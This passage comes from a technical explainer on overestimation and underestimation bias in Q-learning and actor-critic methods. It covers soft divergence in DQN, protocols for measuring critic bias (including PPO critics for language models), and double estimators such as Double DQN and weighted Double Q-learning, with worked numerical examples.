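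They also trained a deep Q-network on CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns 1 for each step, up to 200. With γ = 0.999, the network overestimated the value of the starting state by 1,459, when the correct value was about 181. With γ = 0.97, it overestimated a correct value of about 34 by only 3.47, and the agent balanced the pole just as well. Lowering γ made the factor 1/(1 − γ) 30 times smaller but the error 420 times smaller, so the bias entering each target must have shrunk too.

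Wagenbach and Sabatelli tuned these settings on the same small tasks they reported results on, so the errors may be larger on other tasks. Lowering the discount factor also changes the agent's objective. At 0.6, a reward four steps away is weighted at only 13% of its value, and they warn that Q-learning may then fail to find the optimal policy.

### How the bias misleads the policy and its data

Bias varies between states for reasons unrelated to their value, such as the distance from the end of the episode and the number of available actions. Suppose one door leads to a room with two actions and another to a room with ten. All twelve actions are worth nothing and end the episode, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The maximum estimate averages 0.56 in the two-action room and 1.54 in the ten-action room. Even if the door to the two-action room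 gives an extra reward of 0.5, the agent will on average value the other door more highly.

The same estimates usually determine which data the agent collects. Lee and colleagues warn that when the number of actions differs between states, an agent that explores around its greedy policy favours the actions with the largest bias, which slows learning. Van Hasselt points out that this behaviour also has a benefit, because the agent tries and updates overvalued actions more often, which can lower their estimated values. The agent rarely tries undervalued actions, so it has few chances to correct them.

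Frequent trials don't always fix an overestimate either. The roulette bets were still overvalued by more than $22 after 100,000 trials each, because their targets were inflated too. An agent choosing its own bets from those estimates would have kept gambling. By contrast, the bonus that some algorithms deliberately give rarely tried actions to encourage exploration fades as the data come in.

### Runaway values in deep Q-learning

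Function approximation creates a further problem because changing the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others. A well-known example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) has no choice of actions, so it has no maximization bias. The estimated values are w for state 1 and 2w for state 2, where w is a single adjustable number. All rewards are zero, so the correct w is 0. State 1 leads to state 2, and the agent updates only state 1, moving w towards γ × 2w.

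With w = 1 and γ = 0.99, the target is 1.98. A learning rate of 0.1 raises w to 1.098, which also raises the value of state 2 and therefore the next target. After 100 updates, w is above 11,000. If w starts below zero, it decreases without bound in the same way. Updating state 2 as often as the agent visits it would bring w back to zero.

This failure arises from combining function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, which means learning about one policy from data that another policy collected. Researchers call this combination the deadly triad. Murphy says the divergence occurs because bootstrapping methods usually have no fixed objective to minimise, since they build their targets from their own estimates. DQN combines all three, and the maximum in its targets adds a steady upward bias.

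Van Hasselt and colleagues (2018) trained variants of DQN with 336 different settings on 57 Atari games, three times each. They counted a run as "soft divergence" if any estimate exceeded 100 in absolute value, the limit for true values in these games. Many runs met this criterion, but no run's values grew without bound. With one more adjustable parameter, the values in Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's example similarly exploded at first and then returned to zero.

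One experiment compared four ways of computing the update target to separate maximization bias from the instability caused by a moving target. When the current network both chose and scored the next action, 61% of runs diverged softly. This fell to 33% when a delayed copy of the network chose the action and the current network scored it, which weakens the maximization bias but keeps the moving target. The two methods that used the delayed copy for scoring were the most stable, whichever network chose the action. Both problems therefore contributed to the divergence, and using the delayed copy to score actions helped more than using it to choose them.

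A target network slows the accumulation of bias but does not stop it. If DQN fully fitted its targets between copies, each copy would count as one round in the formula for constant bias. With γ = 0.99 and a copy every 10,000 steps, the error would reach half its limit after 690,000 steps, early in a training run of 50 million steps. Chen, Schomaker and Wiering (2021), in *An Investigation Into the Effect of the Learning Rate on Overestimation*, likewise note that target networks and replay improve stability but do not remove the overestimation.

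Learning can be stable without a target network. When values are stored in a table, an average round of updates always shrinks the largest error, but when a network estimates them, side effects on other states can enlarge it. In *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) analysed when this happens and used their analysis to design an algorithm that learned stably on simulated movement tasks with neither a target network nor a second critic.

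Bootstrapping less often made soft divergence much less common in the Atari experiments. Among runs with the plain Q-learning target, 94% diverged softly when they bootstrapped after one step, compared with 21% when they first added up ten actual rewards. Bootstrapping after ten steps also lowers the limit in the formula for constant bias, because the old error enters the target multiplied by γ¹⁰. The limit becomes b/(1 − γ¹⁰), which for b = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 is about 1.05 instead of 10.

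Replaying surprising transitions more often makes the data less like what the agent normally encounters, and it raised Q-learning's divergence rate from 52% to 77%. Larger networks also diverged more often than small ones (67% against 53%), although van Hasselt and colleagues (2018) had predicted the opposite. The larger networks still scored better.

Across all settings, unrealistic values tended to go with low scores, but some Q-learning runs played reasonably well with estimates around 1,000, presumably because the estimates still ranked the actions in roughly the right order. The setting with the best median score combined the plain Q-learning target with ten-step returns, a large network and uniform replay.

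## How value bias is measured

If no return can exceed 100, an estimate of a million is obviously wrong, but an estimate of 60 could be correct or far too high. To find out which, researchers run the policy and compare the estimates with the rewards it actually collects.

### The basic procedure

1. Freeze the agent's networks, so that neither the policy nor the estimates change during the test.
2. Run the policy whose value the critic estimates (the greedy policy for Q-learning, the actor's policy for an actor-critic method).
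3. At each step t, record the estimate Q(sₜ, aₜ) and the reward rₜ.
4. When the episode ends, work backwards to get the return from each step: Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁, with a return of zero after the end.
5. Average the differences over all N recorded steps: bias = (1/N) Σ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Gₜ].

Suppose an episode gives rewards of 1, 0 and 2, and γ is 0.9. The return from the last step is 2, from the middle step 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and from the first step 1 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 2.62. If the critic's estimates for the first, middle and last steps were 3, 2 and 2.5, they exceed the returns by 0.38, 0.2 and 0.5. The measured bias is the mean of these differences, 0.36, and a positive value means overestimation.

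Any single return depends on luck, but the average over many runs approaches the true value. Steps from the same episode share most of their later rewards, so a thousand steps from one episode contain much less information than a thousand steps from different episodes.

### Three published protocols

Van Hasselt and colleagues (2016) tested DQN and Double DQN, a variant that chooses the next action with one network and scores it with another. They ran evaluation phases of 125,000 steps at regular points in training, and in each phase they averaged the highest action-value estimate from each state the agent visited. They measured the true value only after training, by running the best policy found and averaging its discounted returns. Their plots therefore show the estimates as a changing curve and the true value as a flat line.

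The curve of value estimates is comparable with the line showing the best policy's measured return only at the end of training. Early in training, the agent has a different and usually worse policy, so an estimate below the line may still be too high for that policy. Even at the end, the agent's final policy need not be its best one. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (Waltz and Okhrin, 2022) avoids the problem by pausing training at fixed intervals and measuring the current policy's returns.

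In their work on TD3, Fujimoto and colleagues also estimated the true value by running the current policy. On two simulated walking tasks, they compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average discounted return of 1,000 episodes started from states in the replay buffer. This comparison gives the overall bias throughout training, but not the error in any particular state.

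In *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) introduced REDQ, an algorithm that trains an ensemble of critics and makes many updates per step of experience. To measure its value bias, they ran test episodes with the current policy, subtracted the return from the estimate for every state and action visited, and reported the mean and standard deviation of the differences.

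| Protocol | Estimates from | Returns from | Policy tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double DQN | States visited in 125,000 steps | Several episodes after training | Best policy found |
| TD3 | 10,000 states | 1,000 episodes starting from replayed states | Current policy |
| REDQ | Every state and action in the test episodes | The same states and actions | Current policy |

Chen and colleagues also divided each difference by the absolute value of the average return to get the normalized bias. Returns grow as an agent improves, and an error of 20 matters more when the average return is 40 (a normalized bias of 0.5) than when it is 400 (0.05). The measure becomes unreliable when gains and losses nearly cancel, because the average return is then close to zero.

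### Why the spread matters as much as the mean

A uniform error doesn't change how actions rank, so Chen and colleagues conclude that a nearly uniform bias can be better than an uneven one with a smaller average. A critic whose estimates are 3 too high half the time and 3 too low the other half has a mean bias of zero, but it can rank an action above one that is worth almost 6 more.

Their experiments fit this argument. They compared REDQ with an ensemble that averages its critics and with a version of SAC, all making 20 updates per step. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the averaging ensemble had a mean bias slightly closer to zero than REDQ's. On Humanoid, SAC's was slightly closer. In both cases, that method's bias had a larger spread than REDQ's, and it learned more slowly. The algorithms also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the spread caused the slower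 learning.

The measured spread also includes luck. If each difference uses one return,

variance of the differences = variance of the critic's errors + average variance of the returns.

Suppose every state leads to a return of 0 or 100 with equal probability. A perfect critic estimates 50 each time, yet the differences between its estimates and the observed returns have a standard deviation of 50. Averaging the returns of K independent runs from the same state and action divides the variance due to chance by K, but this requires a simulator that can restart from that state.

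A small spread over the actions a policy takes does not show that the critic ranks the alternatives correctly, because the test does not include them. To check an alternative, a researcher can force the agent to take it once and then let the policy continue.

### Recordings that stop too early

Many tasks have no natural end, so the recording stops at a time limit. Suppose an agent earns 0.1 per step forever and γ is 0.99. The true value is 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, but a hundred recorded steps add up to only

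0.1 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰)/(1 − 0.99) = 6.34.

A perfect critic estimates 10, so it appears to be 3.66 too high. The apparent error is larger for states later in the recording, because fewer recorded rewards follow them. Averaged over all hundred steps, the critic appears to overestimate by 6.28.

The usual fix is to bootstrap the last step by adding the critic's own estimate for the state where the recording stopped, discounted by the number of steps taken to reach it. In this example, that adds 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 10 = 3.66, which brings the total back to 10.

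If the critic is wrong, however, the repair puts part of its error into the supposedly true value. Suppose it estimates 15 everywhere, which is 5 too high. The corrected return is 6.34 + 0.366 × 15 = 11.83, so the measured bias is 3.17 instead of 5. With n recorded steps left, the test detects a fraction 1 − γⁿ of a uniform bias:

| Recorded steps left | Sum of rewards | Apparent bias of a perfect critic | Share of a real bias detected after bootstrapping |
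|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9.93 | 0.07 | 99% |
| 100 | 6.34 | 3.66 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.96 | 9.04 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 9.90 | 1% |

Both problems shrink if researchers measure only states that have many recorded steps after them. *High-confidence error estimates for learned value functions* (2018) gives a formula for how many. If no reward exceeds R and the missing part of the return may be at most δ, the recording must continue for at least

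log(δ(1 − γ)/R) / log γ

steps. With R = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, that is 459 steps. In a task with a limit of 1,000 steps, only the first 540 or so states of an episode would then qualify, and they may not be typical of the rest.

*Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which uses measured returns to adjust its critics during training, tested this trade-off. Counting only one future step failed to control the bias and performed much worse, while all the larger step counts worked about equally well. Losing some of the states therefore did little harm in those experiments.

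The time limit on episodes is rarely a problem for measuring value bias on Atari. Nagarajan and colleagues stopped test episodes after 27,000 steps, or 30 minutes of play, and bootstrapped from the last state. Bootstrapping would be a mistake if the game itself had ended, because no rewards would follow. In 37 of the 57 games, no episode reached the limit. In the episodes they cut off, the discount reduced the weight of the bootstrapped value to less than 0.005 for over 98% of the states and actions.

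### When the estimate and the return describe different things

Nagarajan and colleagues let the agent choose a random action one time in a thousand during tests, because a fully greedy agent can get stuck. In Breakout, for instance, the player must press "Fire" to launch a new ball after losing a life, and an agent that always picks another action will wait forever. The random moves bias the measurement slightly, because the returns no longer come from exactly the greedy policy. Nagarajan and colleagues say that moderate randomness generally improves performance. When it does, a critic that is correct about the greedy policy appears to underestimate slightly. At this rate, about 10% of hundred-step stretches contain a random choice, compared with over 99% at the 5% rate that van Hasselt and colleagues used to compare game scores. A critic that estimates the value of a randomised policy,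 such as SAC's, should be tested with that policy's randomness, because removing it would cause a mismatch.

SAC's critic includes future entropy bonuses, which reward random actions, in its value estimates, but the rewards from the environment don't include them. If the bonus averages 0.1 per step and γ is 0.99, a perfect critic appears to be 0.99 × 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 9.9 too high. With continuous actions the bonus can be negative, which makes the critic look too low. The REDQ critics learn from targets that include the bonus, but Chen and colleagues define the true value as an ordinary discounted return. Anyone repeating the measurement has to add the bonuses to the returns or subtract them from the estimates.

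Atari agents usually train on rewards clipped to between −1 and 1. If every hit in a game is worth 50 points, the agent learns to expect a reward of 1 per hit, so its estimates look 50 times too low when compared with returns computed from the raw points. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore clip the rewards before computing the returns.

Fujimoto and colleagues started test episodes from states in the replay buffer. This gives a correct value for each starting state because the current policy chooses every action that follows. But the buffer includes states that only older policies visited, so the average bias over the sampled states may differ from the average over states the current policy visits. Computing the return from the old rewards stored in the buffer would be a worse mistake, because those rewards resulted from older policies' actions.

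On real robots, researchers can't restart from any state, and they often have few episodes. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compared critics' estimates with returns from successful episodes in which a person had stepped in to correct the robot. In the stretches of poor behaviour, an existing method overestimated by 0.019 to 0.114 across five tasks, and the paper's new method underestimated by 0.042 to 0.152. This comparison probably makes overestimation look smaller and underestimation look larger than they are, because selecting successes and including human help both raise the returns. If a robot succeeds half the time and success gives a reward of 1, a correct estimate is 0.5, but it looks 0.5 too low when compared only with successful episodes.

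Training runs of the same algorithm can end with very different biases even if only the random seed differs, and more test episodes don't reduce this variation. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained each agent with six seeds and plotted the median, while Nagarajan and colleagues averaged over five. These two summaries can differ considerably. If five runs have biases of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 26, the median is 4 and the mean is 8.

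### Critics in language-model training

Researchers can measure a critic unusually well when it is trained with a language model, because they can restart the model from any unfinished answer as often as they like. *Start Classifying* (2026) used this method on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm that many developers use to train language models. The model solves a maths problem by writing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, so the true value of an unfinished answer is the probability that the model's final answer will be right.

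The study took 7,680 unfinished answers to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and had the model continue each one 256 times. The share of correct continuations estimates an unfinished answer's true value with a standard error of at most about 0.03. PPO's usual critic, which learns by minimising squared error, overestimated the value of answers likely to fail and underestimated the value of answers likely to succeed.

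Overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in an average. Suppose half the unfinished answers have a 10% chance of success and the critic estimates 40%, while the other half have a 90% chance and the critic estimates 60%. The mean bias is zero, although every estimate is off by 30 points. If 80% of the answers come from the group likely to fail, the same critic has a mean bias of +18 points, so the measured bias depends on how hard the test problems are.

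Sorting the answers this way requires the 256 continuations. If researchers sorted them by a single outcome, even a perfect critic would seem too high on failures and too low on successes, since a correct estimate of 50% is above 0 and below 1. A critic that can't tell good answers from bad ones and gives them all the average value will also show this pattern. Expected calibration error is a useful second check because it groups answers by their estimates and compares each group's average estimate with its true success rate. It was about 0.26 for the squared-error critic, so the estimates were wrong even by this measure. A critic trained to classify values into 101 narrow ranges did better, at 0.21.

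The overestimates cannot be maximization bias. In this set-up, the critic's target at every token is simply the final result, 0 or 1, so it involves no maximum and no bootstrapping. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found that PPO critics give similar values throughout an answer even where the true chance of success changes sharply. They call this value flattening and trace part of it to the squared error. For an answer with T tokens, estimates v₁, …, v_T with average v̄, and final result R,

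(1/T) Σ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (vₜ − v̄)².

The last term penalises variation within the answer. If the result is 1, estimates of 0.2 and 0.8 give a mean squared error of 0.34, while two estimates of 0.5 give 0.25. This penalty cannot be the whole explanation, because the true probabilities still minimise the squared error over many answers. Li and colleagues also found that neighbouring tokens, whose preceding text is almost identical, push the critic's parameters in similar directions. When they trained the critic on only three well-separated points per answer, its squared error relative to repeated continuations fell by 36% at 30% of the way through an answer, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%.

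The same flattening appeared in FrozenLake, a small grid game in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. Comparison with the known true values showed that the critic's estimates became smoother and less accurate as the grid grew.

These errors affect the policy because PPO adjusts it according to the result minus the critic's estimate. In *Start Classifying*, this difference averaged −0.597 for wrong answers and +0.227 for right ones late in training, so each failure had a much larger effect on average than each success. With the classifying critic, the averages were −0.466 and +0.458. Equal sizes don't by themselves show that a critic is accurate, because a perfect critic's differences average zero over all answers. If only a third of the answers are right, the average for right answers should be twice the size of the average for wrong ones.

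Testing one critic with 256 continuations per state took almost two million continuations, so developers usually monitor statistics that require less computation. One is explained variance, which is 1 minus the variance of the errors divided by the variance of the targets. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) reports a case where this statistic was misleading. The targets partly consisted of the critic's own earlier estimates, and explained variance quickly approached 1, its maximum, while training remained unstable. Explained variance also cannot detect uniform bias, because adding the same amount to every estimate leaves the variance of the errors unchanged.

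The critic's training loss is also an unreliable measure of bias. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Privy to the Foil*, split the expected squared error against the final result into the critic's own squared error and the variance of the result. If an answer has a 50% chance of success, a perfect estimate has an expected loss of 0.25. If another answer has a 10% chance and the critic estimates 30%, the expected loss is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13, even though the estimate is three times the true chance.

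## Double estimators, which choose with one estimate and score with another

The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high because the lucky error that puts an option first also inflates its estimated value. A double estimator uses two independent sets of estimates, choosing an option with one and taking that option's value from the other, so the errors that influence the choice don't affect the value. Van Hasselt introduced the method to reinforcement learning in 2010 and knew of no earlier work on it, but *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) traces it to a 1974 article by Stone.

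### Why the double estimator does not overestimate

Suppose A₁, …, Aₘ and B₁, …, Bₘ are two sets of unbiased estimates of the same true values μ₁, …, μₘ, and the errors in B are independent of those in A. Let c be the option with the highest estimate in A. The double estimate is B_c, and it cannot be too high on average:

1. Hold A fixed, which also fixes c. The choice gives no information about the errors in B, so B_c averages μ_c.
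2. No option is worth more than the best one, so μ_c ≤ max μᵢ.
3. Both statements hold for every possible A, so E[B_c] = E[μ_c] ≤ max μᵢ.

The double estimate is too low on average exactly when A sometimes ranks a worse option first. It has no bias if all the options are equally good, or if the errors are too small to change which one ranks first. The equality in step 3 also means that the double estimate is correct on average for the value of the chosen option. It is too low only as an estimate of the best option's value.

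Suppose two options are worth 1 and 0, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The higher estimate averages 1.20. A double estimator picks the better option 76% of the time, so its estimate averages 0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 0 = 0.76.

This assumes that a second set of equally good estimates is available. If both sets must come from splitting the same data in half, the standard deviation of each error rises to 1.41. The chance of picking the better option then falls to 69%, so the average falls to 0.69.

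| Method | Average | Bias | Standard deviation | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher of the two estimates | 1.20 | +0.20 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Double, with a second full data set | 0.76 | −0.24 | 1.09 | 1.11 |
| Double, with the data split in half | 0.69 | −0.31 | 1.49 | 1.52 |
| Double, split both ways and averaged | 0.69 | −0.31 | 1.22 | 1.26 |

The last row uses each half once to choose and once to score, then averages the two results. This reduces the variance by less than half, because the two results depend on the same data. Even so, the plain maximum has the smallest typical error in this example. The double estimator does better when many options are about equally good, because the plain maximum is then far too high.

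### Double Q-learning

Van Hasselt's algorithm keeps two tables of action values, Q₁ and Q₂, and repeats these steps:

1. In state s, choose an action a using both tables, for example by acting greedily on their average most of the time. Observe the reward r and the next state s′.
2. Toss a coin to decide which table to update.
3. For Q₁, find the action b with the highest Q₁(s′, b), and update Q₁(s, a) ← Q₁(s, a) + α [r + γ Q₂(s′, b) − Q₁(s, a)].
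4. For Q₂, do the same with the tables swapped.

Suppose the next state has two actions. Q₁ values them at 5 and 3, and Q₂ values them at 2 and 4. The reward is 1 and γ is 0.9. If the coin picks Q₁, Q₁ chooses the first action and Q₂ scores it, so the target is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. Q-learning with Q₁ alone would have used 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. If the coin picks Q₂, Q₂ chooses the second action and Q₁ scores it, so the target is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7.

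Van Hasselt proved that both tables converge to the optimal values with probability one if:

- there are finitely many states and actions, and the discount factor is below 1;
- the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and both tables keep receiving updates;
- the learning rates for each entry add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number;
- the rewards have finite variance.

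Learning rates of 1/n and 1/n^0.8 meet the third condition, but a constant rate does not. In the proof, the target for Q₁ is the ordinary Q-learning target plus γ [Q₂(s′, b) − Q₁(s′, b)]. The ordinary part shrinks the errors as it does in Q-learning, and the extra term vanishes because the updates steadily draw the two tables together.

Q-learning converges under similar conditions, so the practical difference is in the errors each method makes before it converges. Double Q-learning had a clear advantage in the roulette experiment, but its results on van Hasselt's nine-square grid were more mixed. Across 10,000 runs, it found better policies and collected much more reward than Q-learning, but after 10,000 steps its estimate for the starting square was not much closer to the correct value.

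Sutton and Barto's textbook has an even smaller test. Going right from the first state ends the episode with a reward of zero. Going left leads to a second state, where every action gives a reward of −0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. An agent that explores 10% of the time should go left in 5% of episodes. In the eight-action version in *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing*, Q-learning still went left nearly twice as often as it should after 500 episodes, while Double Q-learning went left about 6% of the time.

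*Analysis of approximate linear programming solution to Markov decision problem* (2025) also found Double Q-learning slightly above the 5% line in this test, and attributed this to a remaining positive bias. Another possible explanation is the textbook's constant learning rate of 0.1, which keeps the estimates fluctuating, so even an unbiased estimate of −0.1 would sometimes rise above zero and send the agent left.

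### Double DQN

Double DQN, which van Hasselt and colleagues introduced for deep networks, needs no second trained network. It chooses with the current network, θ, and scores with the delayed copy that DQN already keeps, θ⁻:

y = r + γ Q(s′, b; θ⁻), where b is the action with the highest Q(s′, b; θ).

DQN uses θ⁻ both to choose b and to score it, so Double DQN changes only how b is chosen. Van Hasselt and colleagues kept all of DQN's settings and compared the two algorithms on 49 Atari games. They converted each score to a scale on which random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%.

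| Test | DQN | Double DQN | Double DQN, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard starts, 5 minutes, median | 93.5% | 114.7% | not tested |
| Standard starts, 5 minutes, mean | 241.1% | 330.3% | not tested |
| Starts from human play, up to 30 minutes, median | 47.5% | 88.4% | 116.7% |
| Starts from human play, up to 30 minutes, mean | 122.0% | 273.1% | 475.2% |

These were record results in 2016. The medians are more informative than the means, because a few games can dominate a mean. On Double Dunk, for instance, the normalized score rose from 17% to 397%, but this took a gain of only about 12 points, because the human tester had beaten random play by just 3.1. In the five-minute test, the change came with lower scores on some games, including Centipede (from 63% to 21%) and Atlantis (from 452% to 321%).

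### Why a delayed copy is only partly independent

The proof requires the scoring errors to be independent of the choosing errors. If both sets have normal errors with the same standard deviation and a correlation of ρ, each scoring error is on average ρ times the corresponding choosing error. In the example with options worth 1 and 0, the choosing error of the selected option averages 1.20 − 0.76 = 0.44, so

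average double estimate = 0.76 + 0.44ρ.

With a correlation of 0.9, the average is 1.16, and most of the overestimation remains. At about 0.55, the average is 1, because the remaining upward error cancels the loss from sometimes choosing the worse option. Training a network does not keep the correlation at that level, and the right level would differ between states.

Right after each copy, the two networks in Double DQN are identical, so ρ is 1 and the target is the same as in Q-learning. The networks then drift apart until the next copy. For this reason, van Hasselt and colleagues lengthened the interval between copies from 10,000 to 30,000 steps in the tuned version. They also reduced random exploration and simplified the output layer, so the longer interval alone does not account for the tuned version's higher scores. Even after 30,000 steps, the agent has replaced only 3% of a million-transition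 replay buffer. Both networks have therefore learned from mostly the same data and tend to overvalue the same actions.

Nagarajan and colleagues tested Double DQN on 57 Atari games. It overestimated in all of them except Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent never scored.

### Deep Double Q-learning

Nagarajan and colleagues then adapted the original two-table algorithm to neural networks. Their Deep Double Q-learning trains two Q-functions, each of which learns from the other:

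- A single network ends in two output layers, one for each Q-function. They share all the hidden layers and start with identical weights.
- Each Q-function has a delayed copy. The target for the first is y₁ = r + γ Q(s′, b; θ₂⁻), where b is the best action according to θ₁⁻. The target for the second swaps the roles.
- Every eight steps, the algorithm draws a separate batch of 32 transitions for each Q-function and updates both together.
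- The agent acts on the average of the two Q-functions.

The update-to-data ratio, which Nagarajan and colleagues call the replay ratio, is therefore 1/8, compared with 1/4 for Double DQN. Each Q-function receives half as many updates as Double DQN's single Q-function, just as each table in the original algorithm receives half the updates. Training takes 11% longer.

After 50 million training steps, Deep Double Q-learning overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 of the 57 games. It also had a higher average score over the whole of training in 47 games. Its aggregate score was 31% higher, measured by the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the human-normalized results and averages the rest.

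Separating the Q-functions further reduced overestimation but did not reliably improve play. When Nagarajan and colleagues gave each Q-function its own network, the estimates were often too low, and the gain over Double DQN shrank to 23%. An intermediate version, which shares only the convolutional layers that process the image, also often underestimated, but it gained 32%. The best design varied greatly between games, as these average scores from late in training show:

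| Game | Double DQN | Shared hidden layers | Shared image layers only | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demon Attack | 9,060 | 10,496 | 91,867 | 99,211 |
| Seaquest | 6,415 | 19,617 | 30,658 | 9,693 |
| H.E.R.O. | 27,156 | 18,282 | 13,710 | 13,596 |
| Venture | 629 | 1,160 | 6 | 0 |

In another test, on 11 games, the agent sent each transition at random to one of two half-sized replay buffers, and each Q-function trained on only one buffer. This cut overestimation substantially. The version with shared layers played slightly worse than before, and the version with separate networks played much worse. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that training on different data requires the networks to generalize better, and that sharing layers makes this easier.

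The lower replay ratio does not explain the results by itself. On the same 11 games, Deep Double Q-learning with a ratio of 1/4 still overestimated less than Double DQN, although it played worse than with 1/8. Double DQN did not benefit from a ratio of 1/8. But other differences could have contributed to the higher scores. Averaging the two Q-functions when the agent acts cancels some of their noise, and training both may improve the layers they share.

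### When the estimates are too low

Zhang, Pan and Kochenderfer, in *Weighted Double Q-learning* (2017), simulated choices among 128 options to see how the two biases depend on the true values.

| True values of the 128 options | Bias of the highest estimate | Bias of the double estimator |
|---|---|---|
| All 0 | +2.66 | −0.06 |
| Evenly spaced from 1/128 to 1 | +2.19 | −0.33 |
| One worth 1, the rest 0 | +1.62 | −0.86 |

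The double estimator is nearly unbiased when the options are equal. When only one option is good, it usually selects and scores a worthless one instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Weighted Q-Learning* (2020) concludes from this kind of difference that Double Q-learning suits problems where the actions have similar values, as in very random tasks with long horizons or many actions. When action values differ widely, as in short, predictable tasks with few actions, Q-learning's overestimation may be harmless or even useful.

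Q-learning and Double Q-learning both fail on some problems. Zhang and colleagues changed van Hasselt's grid so that the goal gave a random reward of −30 or +40 and every other move gave −6 or +4. On grids from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6, agents trained with either algorithm often valued the goal below other squares and did not head for it. Zhang and colleagues attribute Q-learning's failure to overestimation away from the goal and Double Q-learning's to underestimation at the goal. But all four actions at the goal have the same average reward, 5, so the choice among them does not change the expected reward, and the double estimator's own bias cannot fully explain the low values there. Early losses of 30 probably contributed by making the agent less likely to return.

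### How learning can settle on the wrong value

Ren and colleagues found that underestimation can also delay learning for a long time. Their example has two states and a discount factor of 0.99. In the second state, both actions give a reward of 1 and lead back to that state, so its value is 100. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 1.1 or move to the second state for a reward of 1. The agent should stay, because staying forever is worth 110 and leaving is worth 100.

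In each round, the algorithm computes a target for every action and adds a fresh random error between −1 and 1. It chooses with one set of noisy values and scores with another. To simplify the analysis, both sets share the same target, unlike in van Hasselt's algorithm. If v is the current value of the first state and the second state already has its correct value, the target for staying exceeds the target for leaving by

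d = (1.1 + 0.99v) − 100.

When d is between 0 and 2, the algorithm chooses to stay with probability p = 1 − (2 − d)²/8. When d is larger, it always chooses to stay. The new value of the first state averages 100 + pd, so v stops changing on average when v = 100 + pd. This equation has three solutions, called fixed points:

| Value of the first state | Chance of choosing to stay | Effect of an average update nearby |
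|---|---|---|
| 100.162 | 62.2% | Moves the value closer |
| 101.159 | 92.9% | Moves the value away |
| 110 | 100% | Moves the value closer |

If an agent's value starts below 101.159, it therefore tends towards 100.162 until a run of lucky errors carries it past the threshold. In a simulation with normally distributed errors and a learning rate of 0.01, nearly a third of 1,000 runs had not found the optimal solution after 200,000 rounds.

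Several fixed points can exist because a higher target for the better action both raises that action's score and makes the algorithm choose it more often. When v is 101, a small increase in the target for staying raises the next value by about 1.14 times as much, which more than offsets the discount of 0.99. Ren and colleagues proved that an algorithm with an amplification above 1 has several fixed points in at least one problem. They also proved that each fixed point of the double estimator is the true value of some policy. For instance, an agent that stays 62.2% of the time earns 100.162.

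A plain maximum never amplifies changes in this way. With the errors held fixed, changing every target by at most x changes the maximum by at most x, and discounting then shrinks that change. Ordinary Q-learning therefore has exactly one fixed point in this model, a question Ren and colleagues left open. In their example, that fixed point gives a bad policy. Taking the maximum of two noisy values adds 1/3 per round in the second state, raising its value from 100 to 133.3. The first state then settles at about 133.5, and the algorithm chooses to stay only 60% of the time. Double Q-learning can get stuck at a similar policy, but it can also reach the right one.

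As a remedy, Ren and colleagues set a lower bound on the target. They build a simplified model of the game from the replay buffer by merging screens that look the same at low resolution, and calculate the model's values directly. The target is the higher of the usual double estimate and the model's value. In the two-state example, a lower bound of 100.5 was enough to help the agent escape. The method also improved on Double DQN in most of the Atari games they tested, although the simplified model alone could not match deep Q-learning. If the model's values are too high, the lower bound passes that error into the targets.

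### Mixing the estimates and testing the differences

*Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging* (2024) objects that users cannot control the size of the bias in either Q-learning or Double Q-learning, and proposes a variant with a setting that adjusts it. Zhang and colleagues had earlier combined the two algorithms. When their weighted Double Q-learning updates Q₁, it replaces the value of the next state with

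β Q₁(s′, b) + (1 − β) Q₂(s′, b), where β = g/(c + g).

Here b is the best action according to Q₁, and g is the absolute difference between Q₂'s values for b and for the action that Q₁ ranks last. A large g suggests that the actions differ in value. Pure double estimation would then probably be too low, so Q₁ gets more weight. The constant c sets how large g must be to shift the weight toward Q₁.

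No fixed weighting of the two estimates suits every problem. In the example with options worth 1 and 0 and the data split in half, the choosing half's estimate averages 1.40 and the scoring half's averages 0.69. Giving the choosing half a weight of 0.44 makes the combined average almost exactly 1. With two options that are both worth 0, the same weight makes the estimate 0.35 too high on average.

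Letting the weight depend on the gap helps, but someone still has to choose c. Among Zhang and colleagues' 128 options, the best c was infinite when all were equally good and about 10 when one was better than the rest. On roulette, a c of 1 gave the bets a value of $12.87, while a c of 100 gave −$0.11. Zhang and colleagues proposed a rule that sets c from the number of actions and how far the best one stands out. On the modified grids, a fixed c of 10 did better than this rule, and both did much better than Q-learning and Double Q-learning.

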